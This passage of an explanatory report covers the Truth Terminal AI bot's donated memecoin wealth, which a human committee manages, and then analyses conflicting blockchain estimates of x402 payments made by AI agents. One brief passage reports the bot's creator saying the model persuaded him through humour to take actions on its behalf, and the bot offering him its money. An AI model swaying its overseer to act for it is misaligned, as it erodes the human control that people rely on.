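Someone hacked Ayrey. The hacker did not get into Truth Terminal's account or wallets, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, but the team moved the funds to new wallets anyway. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's exposure to crypto talk.

According to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, by January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of donated token, worth $43 million on paper. A single token, BORI, accounted for more than $25 million of that. Vasileva notes that the bot's keepers couldn't readily sell most of the tokens without "essentially killing the projects", because the coins had few other buyers.

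Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by the bot's posts, was easier to sell. Ayrey and a finance committee accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for part of the holding and completed the sale on 21 January, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. The buyer had to promise not to sell in a way that would disturb the market. Vasileva puts the sale at 15 million tokens, worth about $22 million at the market price she quotes, but does not report what the buyer paid. The sellers used some of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. A committee of people made these decisions, the largest known financial decisions in the bot's history. After Ayrey announced the deal, GOAT rose about 16% in a day and Fartcoin fell by about the same percentage.

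Ayrey also set up a foundation that month to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property, with a council of people to act for it. He described the arrangement as a temporary guardianship, CoinGape reported, and the long-term aim is to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. The foundation can sign contracts on the bot's behalf through human custodians. It may also have helped lawyers, who had been looking for a way to assign the tokens without leaving Ayrey with an enormous tax bill on their paper value.

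Ayrey now runs the project through his research lab, Upward Spiral. According to Solana Compass, one person still approves the posts and a small council holds the wallet. Pirate Wires reported that the bot has repeatedly offered, in conversations at the lab, to give Ayrey all of its memecoin money.

### A first step toward agents with money?

Several observers saw the episode as an early sign of AI agents having their own money. Lazar accepts that humans were involved throughout and calls Ayrey "the agent's agent", the person who carries out what the bot can't do itself. He was impressed by how several programs triggered one another. A second AI account, Fi, had a memecoin in its honour and talked with Truth Terminal, while swarms of bots searched X for jokes to turn into tokens. He expects more of these chain reactions as agents become more capable, and thinks small, silly ones are a useful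 warning.

Investors and crypto writers were more interested in the income. Blockworks suggested that memecoins could help AI companies, which attract attention but struggle to make money from it. Kelly Ye, a portfolio manager at Decentral Park Capital who had money in GOAT, told Unchained that the bot could promote the coin without paid influencers, and pointed to its growth from 4,000 to 40,000 holders.

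They were right that a chatbot's posts can prompt speculators to buy a coin. RUSSELL is better evidence of this than GOAT, because its price jumped within minutes of a single post, before a news story could have caused it. But buyers mostly hoped to resell these coins at a higher price, and an agent that needs to buy data every day could not rely on income from such speculation for long.

Armstrong's argument is about agents paying for things, and Truth Terminal did very little of that. Its request to Andreessen came closest, since it listed things to buy, but Ayrey would have had to buy them. Crypto did help Truth Terminal receive funds. Thousands of strangers could send tokens to a published address without asking a bank or Ayrey, and an ordinary bank account could not have accepted memecoins.

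Ayrey's own view raises a harder problem for the idea that agents need wallets. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through its humour, "to take actions on its behalf", and that he was unsure whether the agent was the model, the bot or the ideas people were spreading. If Truth Terminal got its money this way, people opened wallets, sent tokens and hired lawyers for it because it entertained them, and it never needed a private key.

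## What blockchain records show about payments by agents

Truth Terminal's owner gave interviews, but most x402 payments come from addresses that nobody has publicly claimed, so researchers have to guess from payment patterns whether an AI agent was involved. Several teams' totals for these payments range from $130,171 to $96.2 million, mainly because the teams counted different things. Even the largest total is tiny compared with what a card network moves in a day, and the part that plausibly came from AI agents is much smaller.

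### What a payment record contains

A blockchain records the amount and time of each payment and the addresses of the buyer and seller, but not what kind of software requested the payment. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain monitoring company TRM Labs, points out that a scheduled script and an AI agent leave identical records.

Even when a real agent makes a payment, a person may have approved it, and the blockchain doesn't show whether anyone did. At launch, Coinbase's Base MCP, a tool for connecting wallets to AI assistants, required the user to approve every payment, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

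Sellers are easier to identify because many of them advertise their services. Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company, found that buyers on Base spent the most on the use of AI models, followed by data and search services, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). But a customer of an AI service may not be an AI. For example, a news site whose script requests a summary from a language model every morning would fall in the same category.

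Some publishers don't distinguish x402 payments from payments by agents. Dune, which supplies blockchain data, files x402 payments under "agentic payments" and labels them, with "high" confidence, as commerce between businesses. Grigera Naón's Fortune article *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) likewise presented Chainalysis's count of x402 payments as a count of purchases by bots.

### Why the totals disagree

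Analytics companies have made the widest counts. TRM Labs covered three blockchains and every facilitator (a service that submits x402 payments) it knew of. Artemis supplied the data for Visa's study and for Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026). Two academic teams made narrower counts. Jin and colleagues followed 21 facilitators on Base for 30 days. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers one contract (a program stored on the blockchain) on Base, and its latest version has data up to September 2026.

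Some of these counts exclude wash trading, in which someone moves money between addresses under common control to make activity look larger.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sandmark | Agent-payment protocols, October 2025 to July 2026, unfiltered | 215.6 million | $96.2 million | 45 cents |
| Sandmark | The same, without suspected fake activity | 144.6 million | $59.8 million | 41 cents |
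| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026, unfiltered | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| FintecDaily, citing Chainalysis | x402 on all chains, to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million | about 30 cents |
| Visa | x402, May 2025 to 21 April 2026, without wash and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | x402 on Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.64 million | $639,049 | 5.5 cents |
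| Shen and colleagues | One contract on Base, November 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 432,913 | $130,171 | 30 cents |

Visa's total and Sandmark's filtered total both come from Artemis, but Sandmark's is four times as large. Most of the difference comes from a surge on the Polygon blockchain after Visa's data end in April. Polygon had no recorded volume from March to May 2026, then handled $12.0 million in June and $29.0 million in July. The same surge may explain why TRM's total is about $43 million below Sandmark's unfiltered total, even though TRM covered Polygon and a longer period. If the Polygon money went through facilitators that TRM had not listed, that would account for nearly all of the gap.

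Very few customers may be behind the surge. From early July, Polygon processed between 224,000 and 248,000 payments almost every day, which looked to Sandmark more like one large automated workflow than thousands of independent users. Polygon had also launched a $1 million programme that refunded transaction fees to facilitators. The payments, at roughly $4 each, are also much larger than the one-cent data purchases that x402's supporters usually describe.

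Two analyses covering nearly the same 30 days found similar numbers of payments but very different total values. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million payments on Base worth $639,049, whereas Artemis counted 11.1 million worth $2.2 million. A couple of thousand large payments that only one team included would be enough to explain the difference in value.

Artemis's filtered figures also conflict with each other. In the monthly series that CryptoSlate reported, payments peaked at 4.85 million in December 2025. Even twelve months at that peak would total about 58 million, roughly half the 109.6 million in Visa's study. Artemis must have used different filters or covered different activity for the two counts, so its filtered figures are best treated as rough estimates.

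x402's own figures are harder to accept. In July 2026 its homepage reported about 75 million payments worth $24 million over the previous 30 days, according to LCX, a crypto exchange. Artemis's total value and average payment size for July imply about 17 million payments. Solana Compass gave nearly the same monthly total as the homepage, 75.41 million, in late August, so the homepage may not have been updating.

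Noah Levine, a partner at the investment firm a16z crypto, had already disputed x402's published data in March, after Bloomberg used them in an article. CryptoRank reported that Artemis backed him. Levine's firm invests in crypto companies, so it had no obvious reason to play down the figures.

### Most payments are tiny, but most of the money isn't

Chainalysis reported in October 2026 that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were for less than 10 cents. In June it had reported that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value, according to crypto.news. Both can be true because a few larger payments can account for most of the value. For example, if an address receives 95 payments of one cent and five of $4, the five larger payments make up over 95% of the total.

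This weakens the argument from card fees, at least by dollar value, because the tiny payments that cards handle worst make up very little of the total. Stablecoins keep some advantage above a dollar, since Stripe's standard fee would still take about a third of a $1 purchase.

Of the payments made through the contract that Shen and colleagues studied, 94.9% were for less than one cent. The median was $0.0012, about an eighth of a cent, but larger payments raised the mean to 30 cents. In March 2026, its busiest month, the contract handled 240,098 payments worth $326 in total.

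By August the contract's traffic had fallen to 1,098 payments. Over the 30 days to early August, Jin and colleagues counted more than ten thousand times as many payments on Base as the contract handled in August. Facilitators can move USDC directly without using the contract, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, and evidently most do. Shen and colleagues' conclusion that x402 had not yet produced a durable stream of payments is therefore too broad.

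Visa's summary describes the average payment on both x402 and MPP, the rival protocol from Stripe and Tempo, as "a fraction of a cent". But Visa's own totals give an average of about 14 cents for x402 and about 22 cents for MPP, which had settled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 transactions. Visa may have meant the typical payment, since a median can be far below a mean. But Chainalysis found that payments of 1 to 10 cents were the most common on Base, so a typical payment below one cent would still need an explanation.

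### Memecoins and money moving in circles

Hodge found that speculation made up much of x402's volume during its first boom in late 2025, with many payments fitting the pattern of memecoin minting. To mint the memecoin PING, a buyer had to make an x402 payment, and these payments were included in the same statistics as purchases of data and computing. People could have bought PING with a short script, and had good reason to, since a script can buy faster than a person.

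Facilitators were also subsidising cheap payments to attract business, and some users were paying themselves. Artemis classed 48% of all payments up to December 2025, and 81% of the total value, as "gamed", its term for operators paying themselves and for bots that exist only to raise the count. There were almost 140 million payments in November and December combined. After the rewards ended, monthly payments fell 96% from their December peak, to 2.8 million in April 2026.

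Shen and colleagues found that on 4 December 2025 their contract handled 2,544 payments worth $103,687, about 80% of all the money it moved in ten months. One address received $9,997, which was then repeatedly split in half and sent on in payments of about $4,999, then $2,499, then $1,250. If every recipient passed on everything it received, the first payment and three rounds of splitting would appear on the blockchain as about $40,000 of payments, although they all moved the same $10,000.

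At least 42% of that day's volume was the same money counted again. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out a separate group of 763 payments of exactly $100.01 each. Excluding that day, the contract's average payment falls from 30 cents to about 6 cents.

Fake activity has since declined sharply, and Artemis flagged only 2.4% of the value in July 2026. This helps the case for x402, but a wash-trading filter detects money that returns to its owner or bots that pad the count. It cannot show whether a payment would have happened without a subsidy, which is the main doubt about Polygon.

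Artemis flagged 82% of all agent payments on Solana to date. Agent payments there totaled $54,000 in July, 99% below the December peak. In August, Solana nevertheless overtook Base in daily x402 payments, according to Solana Compass, which cited the news site Crypto Briefing. The August figures don't exclude the kind of payments Artemis flagged, so they don't show whether real customers had returned.

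### How many payers look like agents

Hodge made the most direct attempt to separate agents from scripts. Starting with the $52.7 million that TRM had found, Hodge excluded addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million of likely commerce.

Hodge then applied two tests for whether a payer was an agent. Under the loose test, a payer counts if its payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. Under the strict test, it must also have kept this up for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6% of the likely commerce since May 2025 (about $154,000) under the strict test and 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the loose one.

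Hodge also estimates that agents spent $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. This is consistent with the strict test's total of $154,000 over 16 months, which averages about $9,600 a month.

The tests depend heavily on Hodge's assumption that a true agent will try various products, so its payments will vary. Hodge counts an address as a script if it keeps paying the same price. But an agent that checks one fixed-price data service every hour would fail, and Hodge acknowledges that many of today's agents may work like this. Conversely, a simple script that uses a language model priced by length of answer would pay a different amount each time and could pass the loose test.

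The one-dollar limit could matter even more. Chainalysis found that payments above $1 carry 95% of the value. If so, a test that accepts only payers averaging less than $1 per payment excludes most of the money. Much of that money came from speculators and people moving funds in circles, but the test would also exclude an agent that spends $20 at a time on computing. The loose test's 7.5% is therefore not an upper limit.

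The strict test uses ERC-8004, a public list of agents kept on several blockchains. The list is little help because anyone can add an entry. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that most entries added up to 13 May 2026 were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Jin and colleagues later counted 40,591 registered agents on Base, more than twice the number of addresses that had made an x402 payment there in the previous 30 days.

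A small number of payers also account for most of the activity. About 4,000 wallets were responsible for roughly 90% of x402's filtered spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. ASPERN, a little-known data site that tracks x402 and several smaller systems, attributes 87% of payments to 446 addresses in *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*. About half of the 39,843 paying addresses it recorded had paid only once, and it could match only 584 of the total to a named agent. This doesn't prove that there are few agents, since many could share one wallet. But counting wallets would be a poor way to test Armstrong's forecast about agents outnumbering humans, because many of the wallets paid only once.

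### The case that real use is growing

The strongest evidence of growth is that payments recovered after the first boom collapsed. In CryptoSlate's filtered series, monthly payments rose from about 230,000 in February 2026 to 2.89 million in May. In July, Artemis counted 11.1 million on Base alone. Speculation is a less likely explanation for this growth than for the 2025 boom, because the average payment on Base was about 20 cents and Artemis flagged very little fake activity.

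Chainalysis reports that new wallets now start spending much sooner after someone first puts money in them. The median wait was 73 days in late 2025 but only 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of the active wallets it tracked received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón reads this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work instead of one-off experiments, which seems right. But a developer with a useful script would behave the same way, so the figures are better evidence of demand for x402 than of demand from agents.

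Chainalysis reports a rise from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to 138 million, but this is a running total, so it would not fall even if activity did. Payments on Base passed 100 million within about three quarters, though growth slowed in early 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. Base then added fewer than 40 million more by the third quarter. Hodge also found that the number of likely agents rose in the spring, peaked around the middle of the year and then fell. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, expects growth to be exponential.

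Growth has also spread to networks outside these totals. On the XRP Ledger, a blockchain with its own token, XRP, x402 had produced 1.43 million transactions by 23 July, according to *x402 Protocol Fuels 1.4M AI Agent Transactions on Ripple XRPL* (Francis, 2026). Merchants had received only 4,463 XRP by July, or about 0.003 XRP per transaction. By October, *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) was reporting 8 million transactions in a single month.

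Big companies such as Visa and Google have joined the x402 Foundation, which makes x402 more likely to last but is weak evidence of how much anyone uses it now.

Sandmark estimated that agent payments made up only 0.11% of activity on seven blockchains between January and July 2026, and 0.19% in July alone. The estimate includes the Polygon surge and assumes that every payer on an agent-payment protocol is an agent.

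None of these figures shows whether agents prefer crypto to cards. Visa's summary doesn't count card payments by agents, although Visa is better placed than almost anyone to do so. MPP's figures are also incomplete, because it accepts cards too and can settle a whole session of purchases with two blockchain transactions. When an agent types its owner's card number into an ordinary online checkout, the card network may not be able to tell the agent from the owner.
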